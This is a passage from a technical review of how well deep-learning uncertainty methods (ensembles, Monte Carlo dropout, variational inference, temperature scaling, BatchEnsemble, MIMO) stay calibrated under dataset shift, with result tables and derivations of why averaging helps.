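| Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | **0.021** | **0.034** | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | **0.110** | **0.299** | **0.572** |
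| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.732 |

Ensembles are clearly better calibrated than the other methods only where calibration is hardest. At the lower quartile, dropout, temperature scaling and SVI all have a lower ECE than the ensemble. At the median, dropout and the ensemble differ by 0.003, which is too little to matter given how noisy ECE is. At the upper quartile, the ensemble has an ECE of 0.110, well below the next best, dropout, at 0.174.

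The ensemble may do slightly worse on the easy versions because averaging lowers confidence. That helps when the member networks are overconfident, but it can make the ensemble underconfident when they are already close to calibrated. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) saw this tendency in a later comparison, *Beyond Deep Ensembles*.

Ensembles compare better on the Brier score. They have the best value at all three quartiles, including the lower one. There they score 0.165, and dropout, in second place, scores 0.215. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, and ensembles were the most accurate method under shift.

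Temperature scaling becomes less useful as calibration gets harder. It removes about 61% of the unmodified network's ECE at the lower quartile and the median, but less than 40% at the upper quartile. One would expect this from a single correction fitted on clean images.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that, as shift increases, methods that account for uncertainty about the network's weights significantly outperform temperature scaling. For ECE on CIFAR-10, almost all the support for that conclusion comes from ensembles. At the upper quartile, dropout beats temperature scaling by only 0.006, and SVI does slightly worse than temperature scaling. The Brier scores support the conclusion better, since ensembles, SVI and dropout all beat temperature scaling by at least 0.037.

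### ImageNet

| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 | 0.899 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | **0.017** | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 | 0.922 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.022 | **0.032** | **0.053** | **0.667** | **0.835** |
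| Last-layer dropout | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 | 0.896 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 | 0.938 |

The evidence for ensembles is strongest on ImageNet. Their upper-quartile ECE (0.053) is below the unmodified network's lower-quartile ECE (0.057), so an ensemble is about as well calibrated on a hard corruption as the unmodified network is on an easy one.

Dropout's calibration and its overall score point in opposite directions. Its median ECE is less than half the unmodified network's, 0.043 against 0.102, but its median Brier score is worse, 0.754 against 0.733. Its median NLL is worse too, at 3.046 against 2.912. Since the Brier score adds a calibration part to a refinement part, dropout probably lost more in separating the classes than it gained in calibration. (ECE only looks at the top class, so some of the loss could also come from badly calibrated probabilities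 for the other 999.)

One possible cause is a dropout rate that was too high, which makes a network less accurate. ImageNet was the only dataset on which Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the methods. Someone who read only the ECE columns would choose dropout over the unmodified network without noticing that dropout had made the predictions less informative.

### Whether dropout beats temperature scaling

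After describing the image results, Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling and last layer methods". The tables list three quartiles each for the Brier score, NLL and ECE, which gives nine comparisons between dropout and temperature scaling on each dataset.

| Dataset | Brier | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout, 3 of 3 | Dropout, 3 of 3 | Dropout, 3 of 3 |
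| ImageNet | Temperature scaling, 3 of 3 | Temperature scaling, 3 of 3 | Dropout, 3 of 3 |
| Criteo advertising data | Dropout, 3 of 3 | Dropout, 3 of 3 | Dropout, 3 of 3 |

So the claim holds for CIFAR-10 and the advertising data, though two of the nine CIFAR-10 margins are only 0.001. On ImageNet it holds for ECE but not for either proper scoring rule. This matters when choosing between dropout, which needs many passes per image, and temperature scaling, which needs one.

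The paper's text also understates how well last-layer dropout performs, describing it as worse than the unmodified network on the shifted image datasets. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout has a slightly higher ECE but a slightly better median Brier score and NLL. On ImageNet, it beats the unmodified network at every quartile of all three scores, and it also beats full dropout on Brier score and NLL. Last-layer SVI's poor reputation is better supported, because its median Brier score, NLL and ECE are worse than the unmodified network's on both image datasets.

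### Rotated and shifted digits

The MNIST results were very different. As the rotation or sideways shift of the digits grew, accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but the Brier scores differed more clearly. SVI had the worst accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under heavy shift, by a wide margin. It was the least confident method overall, and its confident predictions were right more often than those of the other methods. Nearly every method except the unmodified network also beat temperature scaling.

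A weaker form of this pattern appears on CIFAR-10. SVI's lower-quartile Brier score, 0.250, is slightly worse than the unmodified network's 0.243, while its upper-quartile score, 0.604, is the second best, after the ensemble's. But there is no SVI result for ImageNet, and SVI came last on the advertising data.

This is partly because SVI was implemented differently on each dataset. On MNIST every layer had uncertain weights, while on CIFAR-10 only one layer in each block did. Nobody in the study managed to run the MNIST version, which produced the good result, at larger scale.

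The kind of shift may matter too. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, on MNIST digits damaged in a wider range of ways. They drew the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a very slow method that comes much closer than SVI to the exact distribution. These networks were most competitive on digits that were clean, sheared, scaled, rotated or moved. They did badly under noise, fog and changes in brightness, often worse than a single ordinary network.

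Their explanation starts from the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on how well the network fits the training labels. The data then carry no information about that weight $w$, and Bayes' rule leaves its distribution where it started:

$$p(w \mid \text{training data}) = p(w)$$

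Each sampled network has a random weight in that position. This does no harm on clean digits, but if noise lights up the corner, the network multiplies the new value by the random weight and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids the problem because it penalizes large weights, which pushes any weight the data do not need towards zero.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data. In a convolutional network, the result applies to combinations within the small patches that the first layer processes. Sliding a digit sideways leaves those patches largely unchanged, while noise changes them in every direction. The 2019 digit tests, which used a convolutional network, were therefore close to the most favourable ones for a Bayesian method.

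How far this applies to SVI is less clear. SVI treats the weights as independent of one another, and in theory this protects it from most of the problem, though not from the black corners. Izmailov and colleagues measured the accuracy of all three approaches with a fully connected network:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
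| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Variational inference is more accurate on three kinds of corruption and less accurate on three others. It does worse on scaling, which is a geometric change like rotation, so the kind of shift can't explain the whole 2019 result. The table also measures accuracy, while SVI's advantage in 2019 was in its probabilities. Still, the table shows that a test with one or two kinds of shift can easily give a misleading ranking.

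Ovadia and colleagues' remark that SVI is hard to get working on large datasets now needs updating. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and colleagues trained GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch with a variational optimizer called IVON. It matched or beat Adam, a standard optimizer, using nearly the same compute and giving better predictive uncertainty. SVI's absence from the ImageNet tables reflects the methods of 2019 and is much weaker evidence about variational inference in general.

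### Advertising data

On the Criteo advertising data, the model predicts whether someone will click on an ad, and about a quarter of the examples are clicks. Randomising a growing share of the codes creates the shift.

| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | NLL, median | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.788 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
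| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.829 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | **0.393** | 0.577 | **0.085** | **0.116** |
| Deep ensemble | **0.366** | 0.395 | **0.552** | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.403 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.633 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| SVI | 0.512 | 0.512 | 7.479 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Temperature scaling made the probabilities worse on every score at every quartile. The most likely reason is that the network was slightly underconfident on the clean validation data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would raise confidence and add to the overconfidence caused by the shift. Similarly, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibrating more recent image classifiers after training improved calibration on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, but sometimes worsened it under severe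 shift.

The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the codes were random. Decomposing the Brier score shows that the ensemble kept better reliability than the other methods for most of the range, but its resolution fell fastest. Dropout's reliability and resolution both worsened more slowly, so it is hard to say that the ensemble degraded most gracefully on this dataset.

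The ensemble's median ECE is also no better than the unmodified network's (0.100 against 0.097), even though its NLL is far lower. The ensemble probably had fewer large gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the gaps, while proper scores such as NLL penalize large ones more than proportionally. For example, a gap of 0.1 on every prediction gives an ECE of 0.1, and so does a gap of 0.4 on a quarter of predictions and none on the rest. With two classes, however, the reliability term is 0.02 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

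A baseline that ignores the inputs and always predicts the overall click rate would get a Brier score of about 0.38 and an NLL of about 0.57. At the median level of shift, the unmodified network is already worse than this baseline on both scores, and the ensemble is only slightly better. At the upper quartile, every method has a worse Brier score than the baseline. Dropout thus overtakes the ensemble at levels of shift where neither model's probabilities are worth using as they stand, although the models may still rank likely clicks above unlikely ones.

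SVI's scores look like those of a model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty. Each missed click has a Brier score of 2, so a click rate of 25.6% gives exactly 0.512. Ignoring the inputs would also explain why the scores are the same at every quartile. This was a failure of training, so it is not evidence of how a working variational model would perform under the shift.

### How many networks an ensemble needs

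The main results use ensembles of ten networks. Ovadia and colleagues also tested other ensemble sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under increasing Gaussian blur. Performance improved as ensembles grew to 50 networks, but most of the gain came from the first five.

The arithmetic of averaging leads one to expect this. Let $\bar p_M$ be the average prediction of $M$ separately trained networks for one image, $y$ the correct answer, and $\mu$ the average over all the networks that training could have produced. The expected Brier score is

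$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar p_M - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - y\rVert^2 + \frac{V}{M}$$

where $V$ measures how much the networks' predictions vary around $\mu$. Adding networks shrinks only the second term. Compared with a single network, an ensemble of $M$ gets a fraction $1 - 1/M$ of the possible improvement, which is 80% for five networks, 90% for ten and 98% for fifty. Going from five networks to ten doubles the cost and brings another tenth of the gain.

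The same formula applies to repeated passes through one network, with $V$ measuring how much the passes differ, so it also explains the diminishing returns from extra dropout passes. Ovadia and colleagues found that sample size had almost no effect for the last-layer methods, which suggests that samples from these methods barely differ. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) reports no significant difference between 8 and 128 dropout samples on corrupted CIFAR-10, so a new comparison can use far fewer passes than the 128 in the original comparison.

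### Later repetitions of the CIFAR-10 comparison

Seligmann and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a 20-layer ResNet, as in 2019, and several newer methods. Unlike the 2019 tables, theirs separate the severities. The ECE at each level was:

| Method | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 68.9% |
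| Monte Carlo dropout | **0.008** | **0.011** | 0.047 | 0.141 | 62.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.014 | **0.027** | 0.075 | **73.3%** |
| Variational inference | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.154 | 0.268 | 58.4% |
| SWAG | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.032 | **0.018** | 69.6% |

The methods from 2019 showed the same crossover. Dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble on clean and lightly corrupted images, but the ensemble was better from level 3 onwards, by a growing margin. Dropout was also less accurate than the unmodified network, by 6 points at level 5. Variational inference did worse than in 2019, with a higher ECE than the unmodified network at every level.

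SWAG records the weights that a network passes through late in training, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them and averages predictions over samples from it. Its ECE at level 5 is the lowest of all the methods, and lower than its own ECE on clean images. This is because SWAG starts out underconfident, and the usual drift towards overconfidence cancels that error before creating a new one. It was underconfident by 0.042 on clean images and by 0.031 at level 3, and overconfident by 0.012 at level 5. SWAG is a good choice for someone who expects heavy corruption, but on clean images it is about as underconfident as the unmodified network is overconfident.

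The methods ranked in the same order in a smaller replication. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained 18-layer ResNets with five random seeds, with four networks per ensemble and four forward passes for dropout. At severity 5, ECE was 0.323 for the single network, 0.251 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble. They say their results for these three methods closely reproduce the 2019 results.

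The ranking of the methods is more stable than the size of the ensemble's advantage. At the highest severity, the ensemble removed about two thirds of a single network's ECE in the experiments by Seligmann and colleagues, but about a third in those by Zamyatin and colleagues. The single network of Zamyatin and colleagues was slightly more accurate on clean images (94.1% against 92.5%) but much less accurate at severity 5 (55.8% against 68.9%). One difference is that Seligmann and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which they had found to cause much of the loss of accuracy on another shifted dataset. The ensemble's ECE at severity 5 can vary almost threefold between networks, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the network.

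### Which findings hold across datasets

On all four of the labelled datasets from 2019, accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse with shift for every method, except for the failed SVI model on the advertising data, whose scores did not change. Few of the other findings are as general:

| Finding in the 2019 tables | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles have the best median Brier score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
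| Ensembles have the best upper-quartile Brier score | Yes | Yes | No, dropout |
| Ensembles have the best upper-quartile ECE | Yes | Yes | No, dropout |
| Temperature scaling improves on the unmodified network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropout has a better median Brier score than the unmodified network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dropout has a lower median ECE than the unmodified network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

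On MNIST, SVI did far better under heavy shift than every other method, including ensembles. On the other three datasets, an ensemble is the safest default among these seven methods, since it has the best median Brier score on all of them and is only slightly worse than dropout at the upper quartile on Criteo. Dropout is a reasonable second choice for calibration, provided its accuracy and Brier score are checked against the unmodified network on the data being used. Temperature scaling takes almost no extra computation and usually helps on images, but the Criteo result means it can't be assumed harmless.

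How methods rank on calibration with clean images predicts how they rank under very mild corruption, but not under severe corruption. Seligmann and colleagues later trained 15 methods, counting ensembles of Bayesian networks. In their results, the rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE on corrupted images is 0.97 at corruption level 1, 0.54 at level 3 and about −0.1 at level 5.

Rankings also change under corruption when the network varies and the uncertainty method stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 15 pretrained image networks and one untrained baseline that computes random features, then trained a simple classifier on top of each for four satellite and aerial datasets. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images and compared the networks' rankings on clean and corrupted images using Kendall's tau,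 which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For cloud, the tau for ECE was 0.07 at severity 3 and 0.04 at severity 5. Accuracy rankings changed somewhat less, with a tau of 0.39 at severity 3. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but tau declined in the same way under all three kinds of corruption.

Better calibration under shift sometimes comes with worse calibration on clean data. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, ECE under severe cloud roughly halved, while ECE on clean images tripled. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) often found the same trade-off across eight tasks with real-world shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. A method chosen for its calibration on clean data may therefore be worse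 calibrated under shift than the alternatives.

The ranking of methods under moderate corruption predicts their ranking under severe corruption much better than the ranking on clean data does. In the satellite experiments, the ECE rankings under cloud at severities 3 and 5 had a tau of 0.72. For the 15 methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between levels 3 and 5 was about 0.65. An evaluator who can't reproduce the worst conditions a model will meet can still learn much by testing it on moderately corrupted inputs.

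## Whether an ensemble's advantage comes from averaging or from size

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as each of its members. Its better scores under corruption could come from averaging ten predictions or from being a bigger model. If size is the reason, a single network with as many weights as the ensemble should do as well.

### What averaging guarantees

For the Brier score, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Take one input and $M$ networks with predictive distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$. Let $\bar p$ be their average and $y$ the correct answer. Each member's error, $p_m - y$, is the sum of $p_m - \bar p$ and $\bar p - y$. When these are squared and averaged over the members, the cross term disappears because the deviations from $\bar p$ add up to zero. This leaves

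$$\underbrace{\lVert \bar p - y\rVert^2}_{\text{ensemble}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - y\rVert^2}_{\text{average member}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose two networks label a photograph of a cat as "cat" or "dog", and they give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so it gives "cat" 0.7 and scores 0.18. Each member is 0.2 away from the ensemble on both classes, so the variance summed over the classes is $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$, which equals the difference between the average score and the ensemble's score.

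The ensemble beats its average member here but not its best one, which scored 0.02. The ensemble is still useful because nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given image. An ensemble's NLL is also guaranteed to be no worse than its members' average, and in this example it is 0.357 compared with an average of 0.399. The guarantee doesn't apply to accuracy or ECE.

The gain in Brier score from averaging depends entirely on how much the ensemble's members disagree. Ten identical copies of a network have zero variance, so averaging them gains nothing, however many weights they have in total. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) use this identity in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* to study where ensembles get their advantage. The equation in the main text gives the variance the wrong sign, which would make averaging harmful, but the derivation in the appendix ends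 with the right sign.

### How averaging changes confidence

An ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average:

$$\max_k \bar p(k) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_m(k)$$

The ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members when they favour the same class. If the second network had given "cat" only 0.3, its answer would have been "dog" with confidence 0.7. The members' average confidence would then be 0.8, but the ensemble's would be 0.6.

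Averaging lowers confidence where the members favour different classes, and they tend to disagree more on corrupted images. Zamyatin and colleagues found that a four-network ensemble's mutual information, the part of its entropy that comes from disagreement, rose from 0.037 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.176 at corruption severity 5. Averaging therefore tends to reduce confidence most on heavily corrupted images, where single networks are usually most overconfident.

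But if the members are already calibrated, the correction does harm. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why. A calibrated member's average confidence equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the members' average, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members must be underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, put a number on this effect for two classes. If $p$ is the probability given to class 1, they define the deviation from calibration as

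$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{1}[Y=1] - p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the model's actual squared error, and the second is the error it would have if its probabilities were right. The score is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. Averaging lowers this score by twice the variance of $p$ across members, so the more the members disagree, the further averaging pushes the ensemble towards underconfidence. With two classes, averaging lowers the Brier score by the same amount, which is 0.08 in the cat example.

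Experiments have found this harm in networks trained with mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends two training images and their labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Networks trained this way tend to be underconfident on ordinary images. Rahaman and Thiery compared the ECE of twenty individual mixup-trained models with that of their average:

| Data | Method | Individual models | Ensemble |
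|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9% | 9.1% |

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem with deep ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that takes less compute. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. On ImageNet the harm was tiny, and BatchEnsemble's ECE rose from 2.0% to 2.1%. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of each label's probability from the correct class to the others, also harmed calibration, especially when that share was 0.2 or more.

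The proposed remedy is to apply mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident, as measured on validation images after every pass through the training data. Cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of passes, and cars and ships in less than 10%. Compared with ordinary mixup, this cut BatchEnsemble's ECE more than fivefold, and no ensemble lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy.

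Ensembles can lose calibration in other fields too. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to the El Niño climate cycle, reports that the ensembles were still well calibrated but had a worse ECE than almost all of their members. The paper gives the same explanation, that averaging raised accuracy while lowering confidence.

Most of this evidence comes from data similar to the training data. Networks usually drift towards overconfidence on corrupted images, which should offset some of the ensemble's underconfidence. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks may therefore be worse calibrated than its members on clean images and better calibrated on corrupted ones.

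### BatchEnsemble and MIMO

Researchers have tried to get the benefits of averaging without using several full networks. Their methods average several predictions while adding very few weights, so they also help to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of size.

In BatchEnsemble, all the members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ also has two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its own weights are

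$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the signals entering the layer by $s_i$, applies the shared weights, and rescales the results by $r_i$. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than one network. It saves storage but little computation, since every member still has to process the image.

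MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", saves computation as well. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) change only the first and last layers of an ordinary network. With three members, the network takes in three images at once and produces three predictions. During training the images are usually unrelated, and each output has to classify its own. The other two images don't help, so each output learns to ignore them, and the network divides into three subnetworks. At test time the program feeds in three copies of the same image and averages the three predictions, which takes a single pass through the network.

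This adds about 0.03% to the number of weights. To check whether the subnetworks were separate, Havasi and colleagues varied one input at a time. Almost every internal signal responded to only one of the three inputs, and the subnetworks' predictions differed as much as those of independently trained networks.

MIMO's subnetworks have to share the network's capacity, though. On CIFAR, performance peaked with two to four subnetworks. The 50-layer network for ImageNet lacked the capacity for even two independent ones, so the researchers gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training, which let the subnetworks share features. The extra passes and repeated examples also made MIMO's training compute comparable to that of BatchEnsemble or a deep ensemble.

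### Comparing networks of different widths

Havasi and colleagues built their comparison on the Uncertainty Baselines library, using its 28-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR. They also tested two controls. One is a network with three outputs but only one input, so nothing forces the outputs to differ. The other is an ensemble of four networks, each with half the usual number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer.

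| Method | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | NLL, corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 1.050 | 0.153 | 0.239 |
| Dropout, one pass | 68.8% | 1.270 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| One input, three outputs | 76.6% | 0.969 | 0.144 | 0.156 |
| MIMO, three subnetworks | 76.6% | 0.927 | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 77.5% | 1.020 | 0.129 | 0.191 |
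| Four half-width networks | 77.2% | 0.840 | 0.089 | **0.111** |
| Four full-width networks | **77.9%** | **0.810** | **0.087** | 0.138 |

The dropout row is poor evidence about Monte Carlo dropout because its results come from a single forward pass per image, with no averaging.

The half-width ensemble is the best evidence that averaging matters more than size. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its incoming filters times its outgoing filters, so halving both leaves about a quarter of the weights, and four half-width networks are about as large as one ordinary network. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the four had an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.153 for the single network. This was almost as good as the full-width ensemble, which is four times the size. On corrupted CIFAR-100, they were better calibrated than the full-width ensemble.

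Narrow networks may be less overconfident, which would explain part of this. The comparison doesn't include a single half-width network, so it can't rule that out. But MIMO supports the same conclusion. It has the same accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 as the network with one input and three outputs, and is almost the same size, but its ECE is 0.112, compared with 0.144. The main difference is that MIMO's outputs disagree, while the other network's are nearly identical.

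The ImageNet results show the effect of making a single network larger. The table includes a network with twice as many filters and TreeNet, in which two members share the early layers but have separately trained copies of the last ones.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | NLL, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 0.943 | 40.5% | 3.20 | 0.105 |
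| MIMO, two subnetworks | 77.5% | 0.887 | 43.3% | 3.03 | 0.106 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 76.7% | 0.944 | 41.8% | 3.18 | 0.110 |
| TreeNet, two members | **78.1%** | **0.852** | 42.4% | 3.05 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble of four | 77.5% | 0.877 | 42.1% | **2.99** | **0.051** |
| One double-width network | 77.9% | 0.938 | **45.0%** | 3.10 | 0.150 |

The double-width network was 2.9 points more accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images and took about a third less time per image. But its ECE was about three times the ensemble's and also higher than the ordinary network's, so the extra width improved accuracy while making the confidence less trustworthy. The wide network is the better choice for someone who needs only the answers, and the ensemble is better for someone who uses the confidence to decide which cases to review.

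Some of that gap might be easy to close with temperature scaling. The wide network already had an ECE of 0.072 on clean images, and a temperature fitted on clean data would probably remove much of that. The comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled wide network, so it can't show how much of the ensemble's advantage under corruption would remain after scaling.

MIMO and BatchEnsemble did not improve calibration on corrupted ImageNet, although both improved accuracy. MIMO's result is consistent with its shortage of capacity, since its two subnetworks had to share features and were no longer independent.

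Ovadia and colleagues had also tested whether size explained their results by doubling the number of filters in the unmodified and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium to heavy corruption, so the researchers concluded that higher capacity alone did not explain the ensemble's good calibration. This control is limited because doubling the filters gives a network about four times as many weights, but the ensemble had ten times as many. A still larger network might have done better. The half-width ensemble avoids this problem because its total size matches that of one network.

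### The argument for a larger single network

Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its own members under shift, but they argue that a suitable larger network can do the same, so the benefit isn't unique to ensembles.

They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Averaging and extra width mostly helped with the same images, about as consistently as one would expect from two equally good ensembles.

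They also questioned the popular idea that ensembles work under shift because their members disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They measured a prediction's uncertainty by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \text{variance} + \text{average of } U(p_m)$$

In the cat example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, an average of 0.34. Adding the variance of 0.08 gives the ensemble's 0.42.

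Abe and colleagues used ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet to test whether disagreement among members is a warning of shift separate from their individual uncertainty. If it were, members should disagree more on shifted images than on clean ones even when they are individually just as uncertain. Total disagreement rose under shift, but at any given level of individual uncertainty it was nearly the same on clean and shifted images. A few exceptions occurred under artificial corruption, such as one network type under the heaviest Gaussian noise, but they showed no consistent pattern.

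This result undermines the belief that an ensemble can detect unfamiliar data in a way its members cannot. It is still consistent with the averaging identity, because disagreement improves the Brier score on every image where it occurs.

For their last argument, they plotted scores on clean data against scores under shift for large collections of single networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, and then added the ensembles. On error rate, NLL and Brier score, the ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks. Ensembles did better under shift, but only by as much as their better clean scores predicted.

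The double-width ImageNet network is consistent with Abe and colleagues' claim, which is about a single network that matches the ensemble on the score in question. This network matched the ensemble on clean accuracy, but its clean NLL was worse, 0.938 against 0.877. Abe and colleagues would therefore predict the worse NLL it also had on corrupted images. Its calibration under corruption was much worse too. The example shows that a single network that matches the ensemble on the relevant score can be hard to find, and that adding filters is not always enough.

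The claim is much less convincing for calibration. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a single network's ECE on clean data and under shift, so there was no trend to compare ensembles against. Ensembles kept some advantage in ECE on CIFAR-10.1, but on two other shifted datasets their ECE mostly overlapped with that of single networks.

They therefore relied on a related measure, the square root of the average squared calibration gap. On ImageNet this did not form a clear line either. The networks split into two groups, and the fitted trend explained only about 11% of the variation under shift. Ensembles could have a sizeable calibration advantage without standing out from a trend that loose. In Havasi and colleagues' results, calibration on clean ImageNet did not predict whether TreeNet or the ensemble would be better calibrated on corrupted images. TreeNet had a lower ECE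 than the ensemble on clean images, 0.017 against 0.031, but a higher one on corrupted images, 0.073 against 0.051.

A larger network seems a fair substitute for an ensemble when the goal is accuracy or a good overall score, provided it performs as well on clean data. For calibration on corrupted images, the evidence favours averaging. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

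### Ensembles whose members barely differ

If averaging helps because members disagree, an ensemble whose members agree should gain little, however large it is. Results from fine-tuned language models and BatchEnsemble fit this prediction.

Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods, and ensembles built from them, on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. The image tasks included recognising animals photographed by camera traps in new places and classifying land use in satellite pictures from later years. The models for these tasks were convolutional networks, and ensembles of them were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single models. Building the ensemble from SWAG or dropout models instead of ordinary networks improved the results only slightly more.

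Even there, averaging sometimes made predictions underconfident. On the camera-trap photographs, the best calibrated single model used the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around a trained network's last-layer weights. But an ensemble of these models was the most underconfident of all the ensembles.

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to identify toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of reviews. On both tasks, ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that the copies started so close together that they all ended up at nearly the same solution. Such an ensemble has several times as many weights as a single model, but little variance among its members.

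A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also started from a common pretrained model, differing only in their last layers, and still benefited from ensembling. The kind of network or the task must matter too. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so these results don't show that ensembles never help language models. Variational inference applied to the last layer gave the best accuracy on these tasks.

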